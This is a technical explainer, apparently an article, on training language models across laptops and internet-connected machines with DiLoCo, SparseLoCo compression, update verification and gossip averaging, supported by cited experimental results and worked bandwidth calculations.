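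Starting DiLoCo from random parameters, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, raised perplexity by only about 0.1. The method also worked well when each worker had a different kind of text. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent but cut traffic twentyfold. Synchronising more often than every 500 steps brought only small gains.

Prime Intellect's *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) tested the method over real internet connections with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. The company, which pools computers for AI training, used four workers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, in Canada, Finland and two US states. The links between them carried 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The workers trained for 67.5 minutes at a time and then took five minutes to exchange 16-bit pseudo-gradients, so they spent 6.9 percent of the time communicating, almost the same share as the two laptops. Prime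 Intellect also found that using 16-bit numbers did not harm training. Doing the same on the laptops would cut the share of time spent communicating to about 4 percent for two laptops and 11 percent for four.

The larger model learned less well with H = 500, especially early in training. With H = 125, it nearly matched data parallelism for the same amount of computation. In its conference abstract, which is more cautious than the company's announcement, *OpenDiLoCo* reports that DiLoCo uses computation less efficiently in runs with fewer steps. That applies to most of what people would train on laptops.

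### The penalty for more copies

The 2023 experiments gave each additional worker additional text, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of splitting the work. Charles and colleagues kept the total text fixed at about 20 tokens per parameter and divided every batch among one, two, four or eight copies of the model. They synchronised every 30 steps and tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each case. The percentages show the change in final error relative to ordinary data parallelism.

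| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than data parallelism and four did 0.29 percent worse. Even a single copy benefits from the outer update, so a person with one laptop could use it.

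Because error falls slowly as models grow, even these small percentages can represent a lot of computation. According to the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, eight copies of the 124-million-parameter example would end with an error about 2.9 percent higher. An ordinary model with about 92 million parameters would reach the same error with only about 55 percent of the computation, because it is smaller and needs less text. The figure is about 75 percent for four copies and about 90 percent for two.

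These figures give a rough estimate of the laptops' real speed-up. Two laptops process text 1.9 times as fast as one but reach a given error only about 1.7 times as fast. For four laptops the speed-up drops from 3.2 to about 2.4, and for eight from 5.1 to about 2.8, so going from four to eight helps very little. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the measured penalties are for H = 30 and Charles and colleagues found that error rises with H, though less for larger models.

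Part of the problem is that averaging the copies' pseudo-gradients moves the model only a short way, even when each copy has learned something useful. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues report that the pseudo-gradients of different copies are almost at right angles to one another. The average of n vectors of length R that are all at right angles has length R/√n, so the average is about half as long as each pseudo-gradient with four copies, and about a quarter as long with 16.

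One way to compensate is to raise the outer learning rate, the 0.7 in the formula. Charles and colleagues found that the best value rises with both the number of copies and H but hardly depends on model size, so one can tune it on a small model, which takes less compute. Douillard, Rush and colleagues instead average the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately, which keeps the update at full length. With 16 copies of a two-billion-parameter model, using this method for all parameters except the token embeddings raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests. With eight copies the benefit was less consistent.

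Another remedy is to change the optimiser on each device. Thérien, Huang and colleagues say in their slides that DiLoCo's biggest problem is that it performs worse with more workers. Their method, MuLoCo, replaces AdamW with Muon. An update to one layer is a matrix, in which a few directions are usually much stronger than the others. Muon rescales all the directions to about the same strength. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging AdamW's updates loses much of their structure, while Muon's updates agree better in direction and lose less when averaged.

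Thérien and colleagues compared MuLoCo with DiLoCo at sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, and MuLoCo did better at every size. With more than two workers, MuLoCo also lost less performance than DiLoCo when each was compared with data parallelism using the same optimiser. At 15 billion parameters, 16 MuLoCo workers matched ordinary data parallelism with AdamW on language tests. Muon also uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

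*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes IsoLoCo, which evens out the directions once per round, in the outer update, instead of at every local step. With eight workers, IsoLoCo, MuLoCo and a combination of the two finished within about 0.7 percent of one another and more than 2 percent ahead of DiLoCo, so a small group would gain little from using both. If a 2 percent improvement holds for models as small as the example model, it would offset most of the penalty for using eight copies.

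### Training during the exchange

In the basic method, every device stops training during the exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into groups of layers, called fragments, and synchronises them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the devices exchange the first after steps 100 and 200, and the second after steps 150 and 250. This spreads out the traffic without changing the total.

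The devices also keep training while a fragment is being sent. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each device combines it with its own newer version. An equal mix worked well for two copies with a delay of ten steps or more. With more copies, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found it better to replace the local version with the shared one.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues trained with two copies of the model and reached quality similar to that of data parallelism. They also rounded each number they sent to four bits. In their simulation of models with one billion to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were enough for chips to spend 95 percent of their time computing. Data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s to do the same.

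Overlapping the exchange with training would help the laptops more than the smaller bursts would. Even at full precision, an exchange among up to 13 laptops takes less than 500 seconds, so in principle it could happen entirely during training. Eight laptops would then process text eight times as fast as one but, because of the penalty for eight copies, reach a given error only about 4.4 times as fast.

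However, the fragments would not be equal in size. In GPT-2, the table that turns tokens into numbers holds about 39 million of the 124 million parameters. Synchronising that table alone across four laptops takes about 37 seconds, much longer than the delay of a few steps at which the method works best.

### Laptops of different speeds

So far every laptop has taken one second per step. Suppose a second, older laptop takes only 0.6 steps per second. If both take 500 steps, the faster one finishes in 500 seconds and then waits 333 seconds for the other. Including the exchange, the two together average 1.15 steps per second, only 15 percent more than the faster laptop alone. Prime Intellect's fastest worker also sat idle, on a larger scale.

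One solution is to give each device a number of steps that matches its speed. Forgather's *DiLoCo*, a guide to training on consumer graphics cards over an office or home network, uses the rule

H for a device = H for the fastest device × (speed of the device / speed of the fastest device)

rounded down. The older laptop would take 300 steps while the newer one takes 500. They would finish together and average 1.48 steps per second. The devices report their speeds every 30 seconds, so the numbers can change if a laptop gets hot and slows down. It would make sense to give the newer laptop's update more weight, since it has learned from more text. The weighting rule in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* would give it 62.5 percent and the older laptop 37.5 percent, assuming equal batches.

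Devices can also avoid waiting for each other altogether, as in Forgather's asynchronous mode, where a central server applies each device's update as it arrives and immediately sends back the current parameters. As with SmolCluster's old gradients, a slow device's update may be out of date by the time it arrives, and momentum adds to the problem by carrying the old update into later rounds. Forgather can therefore apply single updates without momentum and use momentum only after several have arrived.

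Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a compromise in which a central program, the syncer, merges fragments as soon as a minimum number of workers have reported. It can wait a little longer for others, provided this does not delay training. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips from two generations, with the slowest group 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added another 10 percent of variation in speed.

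| How long the syncer waits | Time spent on useful training | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| For one group | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| For one group, plus a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging whichever update came first kept the chips busy but produced a much worse model. Waiting a little longer recovered nearly all of the lost quality. The speed differences in this test were modest, though. A new MacBook and an eight-year-old one would differ much more, so giving them different numbers of steps seems safer.

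The same system can keep training when some workers fail. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, it spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for data parallelism that continues without failed chips. The five-billion-parameter models produced by the two methods scored about the same.

In the largest demonstration, eight groups of chips in four US regions trained a model with 12 billion parameters. Douillard (2026) says in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the regions were connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s and that training ran more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use data parallelism would have reserved more bandwidth. The more useful result is that training across the four regions ran at about the same speed as in a single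 data centre.

### From data centres to laptops

Much of this should carry over to laptops, because the algorithm does the same arithmetic on a laptop as on a data-centre chip. Two laptops using the same starting model, batches, text and H as two data-centre workers should produce nearly the same trained model, but take much longer. However, laptops will usually train small models, for which the penalty for extra copies is highest, so the good results at 10 or 15 billion parameters are a poor guide to what a few MacBooks would achieve.

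Laptops would also struggle to match the batch sizes. In the 2023 experiments, each worker processed 524,288 tokens per step. The example laptop would need 78 seconds for such a step and almost 11 hours for the 500 steps between synchronisations. Two laptops would then synchronise only about six times in a run of 3 billion tokens, compared with 128 times in the original experiment. One-second steps would avoid this problem, but each batch would have only about six sequences. Douillard and colleagues warn that very small batches can make the workers' training unstable.

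Steps of ten seconds with H = 50 might be a sensible compromise. Each laptop would add up gradients over about 67,000 tokens before updating its parameters. The laptops would still train for 500 seconds between exchanges, so two laptops would spend 7 percent of their time communicating and four would spend 19 percent. H would also be much closer to the 30 steps for which Charles and colleagues measured the penalties.

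In their 12-billion-parameter system, Douillard, Rush and colleagues exchange every fragment once in 24 steps. With those settings and one-second steps, two laptops would have 24 seconds to send data that takes 40 seconds over the radio link. They would need longer steps, a larger H or smaller updates.

Laptops also drop out more often than data-centre machines, for instance when someone closes the lid or walks out of range. DiLoCo tolerates this fairly well, and a laptop that misses one exchange can take part in the next. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of all updates and let the affected workers carry on from their own parameters, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent.

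Devices connected by cable can train larger models, but perhaps not as easily as Forgather's figures suggest. For gigabit Ethernet, H = 500 and one-second steps, the guide calculates that devices would spend 97 percent of their time computing for a model with one billion parameters and 82 percent for one with seven billion. These figures count only one transfer in one direction. With two workers and a separate parameter server, each exchange takes four transfers over the server's cable, which lowers the shares to about 89 percent and 53 percent at 16 bits per number.

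## Covenant-72B: compressing updates to under one percent of their size

DiLoCo makes devices exchange updates less often, but each update is still as large as the model unless the group also compresses it. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters that participants had trained over the internet. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps at a time and then sent an update compressed to 0.7 percent of its full size. This method, SparseLoCo, is also available in Grove.

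### Three ways to shrink an update

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. SparseLoCo uses two bits, which allow only four values. It sorts the numbers it sends from each matrix into four ranges and replaces each number with the average of its range, so the receiver needs only the four averages and a two-bit code for each number. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found that two bits gave the same final error as 32 bits (2.70), but training failed with one bit (4.79). Two-bit rounding alone would reduce the example model's 496 MB update to 31 MB.

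Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the k largest regardless of sign (top-k). The choice affects the final error considerably. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3 percent of the numbers, the error was 2.70 with the largest and 2.98 with a random selection.

The device must send positions as well as values. A position among 124 million parameters takes 27 bits, far more than a two-bit value. SparseLoCo therefore cuts each matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and picks the largest in each block. A position within a block of 4,096 takes only 12 bits.

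Before choosing what to send, DeMo uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, to rewrite each block as a mixture of 4,096 fixed wave patterns. It then sends the strengths of the strongest patterns. When the receiver adds these patterns together, almost every number in the block changes a little, whereas plain top-k would change only a few numbers.

*DeMo* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with synchronisation after every step. For a model with about 300 million parameters, keeping eight patterns per block cut the data each chip sent per step from 637 MB to 7.5 MB. On three standard tests, the model did at least as well as one trained with AdamW, though a thoroughly tuned AdamW did better for the same number of updates. The traffic works out at 12 bytes per value sent, enough for an eight-byte position and a four-byte number. SparseLoCo's 14-bit encoding would shrink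 it about sevenfold.

Some of the same researchers, at Nous Research, had announced even larger savings a few months earlier. In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 32 data-centre chips and cut the data each chip received per step from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB, a factor of 857. They did not describe the algorithm and said they did not yet fully understand why it worked so well. Smaller models learned less well with it.

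The transform seems useful mainly when devices synchronise after every step. Sarfi and colleagues found that with local steps it raised the final error from 2.72 to 2.75, so SparseLoCo leaves it out.

### Error feedback

With error feedback, a device keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next update. If it sent only its largest numbers and discarded the rest, many parameters might never change.

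Suppose every round of training produces changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to parameters A, B and C, but the device may send only one number per round.

| Round | A, B, C including leftovers | Device sends | Device keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 for A | 0, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 for B | 0.5, 0, 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.0 for A | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 for C | 0.5, 0.6, 0 |

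Without error feedback, the device would send 0.5 for A four times, and B and C would not change. The same method corrects rounding errors. If the device rounds 0.6 to 0.5, it keeps the missing 0.1 for later.

### SparseLoCo step by step

As in DiLoCo, every device starts a round with the same parameters θ, takes H local steps with AdamW and computes its pseudo-gradient Δ. It also holds a list e of leftovers from earlier rounds. It then calculates

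a = 0.95e + Δ

u = the k largest numbers in each block of a, rounded to two bits

e ← a − u

The devices exchange their compressed updates u, and each applies the average:

θ ← θ − α × (average of all u)

The factor 0.95 makes old leftovers fade slowly. Covenant AI set α to 1 for most of its run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress began to stall.

SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that compressing DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients while keeping the momentum works badly, and they suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that are sent. The unsent leftovers can serve much the same purpose as momentum, because a change that recurs over several rounds builds up until it is large enough to send. They also take up no more memory than momentum would.

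Covenant-72B used k = 64. A block of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits takes up 131,072 bits. The compressed block takes up

64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

which is 146 times less. The example model's update shrinks from 496 MB to 3.4 MB. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, confirm the 12-bit positions and two-bit values and give the saving as more than 146-fold. Compared with 16-bit numbers, the saving is 73-fold.

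Positions make up six-sevenths of the compressed update. The order of the 64 positions doesn't matter, so in theory about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the saving to about 219-fold. Sarfi and colleagues wrote a code that comes close to this minimum and report negligible delay. Lidin and colleagues found that such codes caused a significant slowdown and stayed with 12 bits per position.

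Sarfi and colleagues tested how compression affects learning by training models with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using eight workers. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronised every 15 steps.

| Method | Share of numbers sent | Size of one update | Number of exchanges | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with AdamW | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
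| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo almost matched data parallelism while sending 3 percent of the numbers in each update. Each worker's updates totaled 2.8 GB over the whole run instead of 2.5 TB.

The best share of the numbers to send rises with H, because more parameters change substantially when training runs longer between exchanges. At H = 50, sending one number in 64, as Covenant-72B did, gave a higher error than DiLoCo (2.89 against 2.81), while sending one in eight gave a lower one (2.78). At H = 250, SparseLoCo had to send at least a quarter of the numbers to beat DiLoCo. Combining a 146-fold saving from compression with the 500-fold saving from H = 500 may therefore make the model learn less well.

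### Every device sends to every other

In an ordinary ring all-reduce, the sums that laptops pass on stay the same size. With top-k, each laptop chooses different positions, so the sum gets longer as it travels round the ring. The simple solution is for every laptop to send its selection to every other laptop. If a compressed update has size s and the laptops share a channel carrying R bits per second, the exchange takes

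time = n(n − 1)s/R

A full-size ring exchange takes 2(n − 1)S/R, so the real saving is a factor of 2 × 146/n, or 292/n, which shrinks as the group grows. The table uses the example model and the usual 200 Mbit/s.

| Laptops | Full update, ring | One number in 64 (3.4 MB) | One number in 32 (6.8 MB) | Real saving at one in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 146-fold |
| 4 | 119 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s | 73-fold |
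| 8 | 278 s | 7.6 s | 15 s | 37-fold |
| 16 | 595 s | 33 s | 65 s | 18-fold |

Grove's stated saving is 32-fold. Keeping one number in 32 would give that figure if one counted only the numbers and ignored their positions and the rounding. If the saving is 32-fold, the update is 15.5 MB, and an exchange takes 1.2 seconds for two laptops and 7.4 seconds for four.

The DeMo paper notes that the data each device receives grows with the number of devices, as it does with all top-k methods. This growth is less of a problem over the internet, where every participant has a separate connection. Peng and colleagues estimated that a participant in their 32-device DisTrO run could receive a step's 86.8 MB in about seven seconds on a 100 Mbit/s home connection. If the same 32 devices shared a 200 Mbit/s radio channel, sending all the data would take 111 seconds.

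Broadcasting becomes more attractive with compressed updates, though it would not save time with full-size ones. Even with only an eighth of AWDL's slots, it would be faster for ten or more laptops. Sarfi and colleagues also suggest adding together numbers that have the same position as the updates travel round a ring. The saving depends on how often the laptops choose the same positions.

Delay also starts to matter when updates are this small. A router connection can delay AWDL by a quarter of a second, which is nearly as long as the whole exchange between two laptops.

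### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate, 6ND. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 took part at some point. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are more powerful than the H100s in Prime Intellect's runs. The training therefore still relied on data-centre hardware, though not on a single large data centre.

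Each participant uploaded its compressed update to online storage run by Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there rather than connecting to each other directly. Each participant therefore had to upload its update only once, which suits connections that upload more slowly than they download.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so participants spent about 94.5 percent of the time computing. The figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run by Prime Intellect that used DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters.

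The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the other figures, though. At 14 bits for one number in 64, each update is about 2 GB, so with 20 participants, each must download up to 38 GB. At the stated maximum speeds, uploading at 110 Mbit/s would take about two and a half minutes and downloading at 500 Mbit/s about ten. Fitting the downloads into 70 seconds would require more than 4 Gbit/s. Perhaps some transfers overlapped with training, or the speed limits applied to only part of the traffic. If participants waited for all the transfers at those speeds, they would have spent about 62 percent of the time computing.

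The scores below are percentages of correct answers, without examples in the question. LLM360 K2 and LLaMA-2-70B come from ordinary data-centre training.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
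| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

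Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less computation than either. That is a good result for internet training, but the models learned from different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SparseLoCo. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU, for instance, came from a final training phase on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* notes that LLaMA 2 is a 2023 model, so Covenant-72B had caught up with data-centre training from about three years earlier.

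### Checking updates from strangers

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval and earn digital tokens for useful work. The tokens gave people a reason to contribute, but also a reason to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update. Covenant AI therefore checked contributions with a system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, as described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025).

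In each round, a program called a validator picks a few participants and tests their updates one at a time. It measures the model's error L on some random text, applies a scaled-down version of the update, and measures again:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that raises the error gets a negative score. These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for the same participant, so the validator uses them only to rank participants. A rating system like those used for games then combines the rankings over time.

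To catch copying, the system assigns each participant specific text to train on. The validator checks whether an update improves the model more on that text than on random text, as it should if the participant did the work. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it shows no such advantage, and the participant's score falls over time.

The validator runs faster checks on many more participants. It confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own to see whether the two copies of the model still match. Before averaging, the system rescales the updates so that no participant can dominate the result by sending very large numbers.

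Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, and a single bad update may get through before the sender's rating falls. Measuring error on random text would probably also miss an update that improves the model in general but teaches it a harmful response to one rare phrase.

The system was also less decentralised than open participation might suggest. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most money at stake chose whose updates counted. Both runs used Bittensor, a blockchain network that records ratings and pays participants. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports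 that Steeves denied one of the charges, that he had suspended payments to the company's projects.

Friends training on their own laptops need almost none of this, but a tool that let anyone within radio range join would need something similar.

### Using SparseLoCo on laptops

Compression lets laptops synchronise more often while spending less time communicating. If four laptops take ten seconds per step, as suggested for DiLoCo, synchronise every 15 steps and send one number in 32, each exchange takes 3.3 seconds after 150 seconds of training. They spend 2 percent of their time communicating, compared with 19 percent for DiLoCo synchronising every 50 steps. For eight laptops, the share falls from 36 percent to 9 percent, so they process text 7.3 times as fast as one laptop instead of 5.1 times.

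They may also learn more from that text. In tests with 178 million parameters, eight workers and H = 15, SparseLoCo and data parallelism both reached a final error of 2.91, while DiLoCo reached 2.97. This is the closest published test to the example model, and the result is encouraging. However, Sarfi and colleagues used data-centre chips and, in their main experiments, about 524,000 tokens per worker in each step. Nobody has shown that the method works as well with the smaller batches that suit a laptop.

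Compression helps much less without local steps. If two laptops take one-second steps and send 3.4 MB updates after each step, they process text about 1.6 times as fast as one laptop. Four laptops are no faster than two, because they spend 1.6 seconds communicating for every second of training.

Laptops could not train a model as large as Covenant-72B this way. A laptop sustaining 5 trillion FLOP per second would need about 3,000 years to do the same computation. Memory is an even firmer limit, because SparseLoCo compresses only what the participants send, and each of them must still hold the whole model. At 12 bytes per parameter, training a copy of Covenant-72B takes at least 873 GB, which each participant spread over eight or more chips. SparseLoCo also stores the round's starting parameters and the unsent part of the updates, which together take another 8 bytes per parameter at 32-bit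 precision. A laptop with 10 GB to spare could therefore train a model of at most about 500 million parameters, and fewer once it has stored the activations. Adding more laptops does not raise that limit unless they split the model between them.

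## Gossip training: synchronising with neighbours and no coordinator

The methods so far need every device to take part in each exchange, which is hard to arrange when some laptops are out of radio range of others or when people come and go. In gossip training, each device averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours. The neighbours do the same with their own neighbours, so updates from one device gradually reach the whole group. No device coordinates the process, and the copies of the model stay similar but not identical.

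### Averaging with neighbours

The standard version is decentralised SGD, which Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) analysed in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* In each step, device i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own batch, collects its neighbours' parameters and updates its own:

θᵢ ← wᵢ₁θ₁ + wᵢ₂θ₂ + … + wᵢₙθₙ − γgᵢ

Here γ is the learning rate, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that device i gives to device j's parameters, which is zero if the two are not connected. The weights form the mixing matrix W, which is symmetric and has rows that each add up to 1, so mixing never changes the average of all the copies. As a group, the copies move closer to that average, although a single copy may move away from it in some rounds.

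The devices have to exchange parameters, because gradients alone would not keep their copies of the model in sync. Hewa Koneputugodage points out in the blog post *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that applying the same gradient to two copies that have drifted apart does not bring them closer together.

Gossip can train a network with about as much computation as a parameter server needs, while its busiest device handles far less traffic. Lian and colleagues proved this for long enough runs, at a time when researchers had long treated gossip as a compromise for networks without a usable centre. The run has to be longer if the devices are poorly connected. In tests with up to 112 graphics processors, gossip was up to ten times as fast as centralised training when the network was slow.

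### How quickly the devices agree

Suppose eight laptops stand around the edge of a large hall, and each can reach only the laptops on either side. Each gives a weight of one third to itself and to each neighbour, as in the ring used by *An Improved Analysis of Gradient Tracking for Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022). For one parameter, the laptops differ from the group's average by these amounts:

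1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71

After one round of mixing, the first laptop differs by (1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3, or about 0.80. The second differs by (0.71 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.57, which is also about 80 percent of its earlier 0.71. The differences shrink by about a fifth all the way around, so the pattern keeps its shape.

A pattern with this property is an eigenvector of W, and the factor by which it shrinks is its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all laptops agree. The second-largest belongs to the disagreement that takes longest to fade, which in a ring is the one between opposite sides:

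λ₂ = (1 + 2 cos 45°)/3 ≈ 0.805

Eleven rounds reduce this disagreement about tenfold, to 0.805¹¹ or about 9 percent of its starting value. With sixteen laptops, λ₂ rises to 0.949 and the same reduction takes 45 rounds, because information passes through more laptops and each one dilutes it by averaging. If all the laptops can reach each other and weight every model equally, including their own, one round removes all disagreement.

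Training also adds new disagreement in every round. For a pattern with eigenvalue λ, the squared disagreement builds up to λ² + λ⁴ + … = λ²/(1 − λ²) times the amount added per round, so eigenvalues other than λ₂ matter too. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) trains on networks that have the same λ₂ but different remaining eigenvalues, and therefore different averages of λ²/(1 − λ²). In the ring of eight, the slowest pattern contributes about 90 percent of the total, so λ₂ alone is a good guide to the total.

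If the laptops are all in range of one another, they can instead pair up at random, with new partners in each round. With eight laptops, each round reduces the squared disagreement to three sevenths of its previous value on average. The table shows the communication each arrangement needs for the example 496 MB model if all eight laptops share a 200 Mbit/s channel.

| Arrangement | Rounds to cut disagreement tenfold | Copies of the model sent | Airtime |
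|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring, mixing with two neighbours | 11 | 176 | 58 minutes |
| Random pairs | about 6 | 48 | 16 minutes |
| Ring all-reduce | 1, with no disagreement left | 14 | under 5 minutes |

Gossip thus needs a lot of traffic to reach close agreement. Even the laptops around the hall could run an all-reduce instead, since a ring all-reduce also uses only links between neighbours. Ryabinin and colleagues describe gossip as less efficient than all-reduce but more robust to changes in the network. Gossip saves traffic only if the devices can learn well while they still disagree. DiLoCo already lets devices drift apart for hundreds of steps, so combining it with gossip is a natural idea.

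### Factored Gossip DiLoCo

Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research (2026) split each synchronisation into two parts in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Mix1 averages parameters in the background while the devices train. Mix2 averages the newest pseudo-gradients, and the devices must stop and wait for it.

```
on every device i, start from the same parameters zᵢ
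repeat:
    in the background:  xᵢ = Mix1 of the devices' z
    meanwhile:          yᵢ = zᵢ after H local steps
    Δᵢ = zᵢ − yᵢ
    Δᵢ = Mix2 of the devices' Δ        (everyone waits)
    zᵢ = outer update of xᵢ, using Δᵢ
```

Standard DiLoCo is the special case with no Mix1 and a full average in Mix2. At the other extreme, the devices can run a full average in Mix1 and leave out Mix2. They then never wait, provided the average arrives in time.

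Suppose two laptops do this, and simply subtract the pseudo-gradient in the outer update. One parameter starts at 1.00, and after the first round the laptops have 0.90 and 0.94. They keep training from these values while they wait for the average, 0.92. In the second round, one laptop lowers the parameter by 0.05 and the other by 0.03. Each subtracts its change from the shared 0.92, which gives 0.87 and 0.89. The 0.04 difference from the first round is gone, leaving only the 0.02 difference from the second.

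Streaming DiLoCo works best when the exchange takes only a few steps. With Mix1, the average only has to arrive before the next outer update, so the exchange can overlap with a whole round of training. But the devices start each round from slightly different points, which makes their pseudo-gradients noisier.

Under simplifying assumptions, the limit on disagreement between devices is proportional to

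F = 1 + ρ₂/(1 − ρ₁)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of squared disagreement that remain after Mix1 and Mix2. A full average has ρ = 0, and no mixing has ρ = 1. With a full average in the background and no Mix2, F is 2, against 1 for DiLoCo. Without Mix1, the limit disappears unless Mix2 is a full average, and the copies can drift apart indefinitely.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight data-centre chips, with H = 100. They used a simulator to calculate the time spent computing, assuming a fixed-speed link between every pair of workers.

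| Method | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens | Time spent computing, 100 Mbit/s | Time spent computing, 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 17.53 | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 18.65 | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Full average in background, no Mix2 | 19.42 | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Full average in background, pairs in Mix2 | 18.80 | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |
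| Pairs in both | 19.37 | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |

At 200 Mbit/s, training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks with the background average alone and 29 weeks with DiLoCo. However, the background average has a higher perplexity, and making up for it takes extra training. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo's own penalties, the difference is equivalent to roughly a fifth of the computation, which would leave the background average about 1.5 times as fast as DiLoCo.

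Raising H is the simpler way to spend less time communicating, but it raised perplexity far more in these tests. With H = 500, DiLoCo spent 85 percent of its time computing at 200 Mbit/s, and perplexity after 10 billion tokens rose to 22.67. The comparison is a little unfair to H = 500, since such a short run has room for only 38 rounds of 500 steps. Still, a group that can communicate while it computes has much less reason to raise H.

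Leaving out Mix2 raises perplexity more as the number of devices grows. With 16 workers and the same total batch, perplexity was 7 percent higher than DiLoCo's, compared with 4 percent for eight. Mixing only in pairs made it 11 percent higher. This matters for groups whose devices are not all in range of each other, because a full average needs a route between all the devices, even when it runs in the background.

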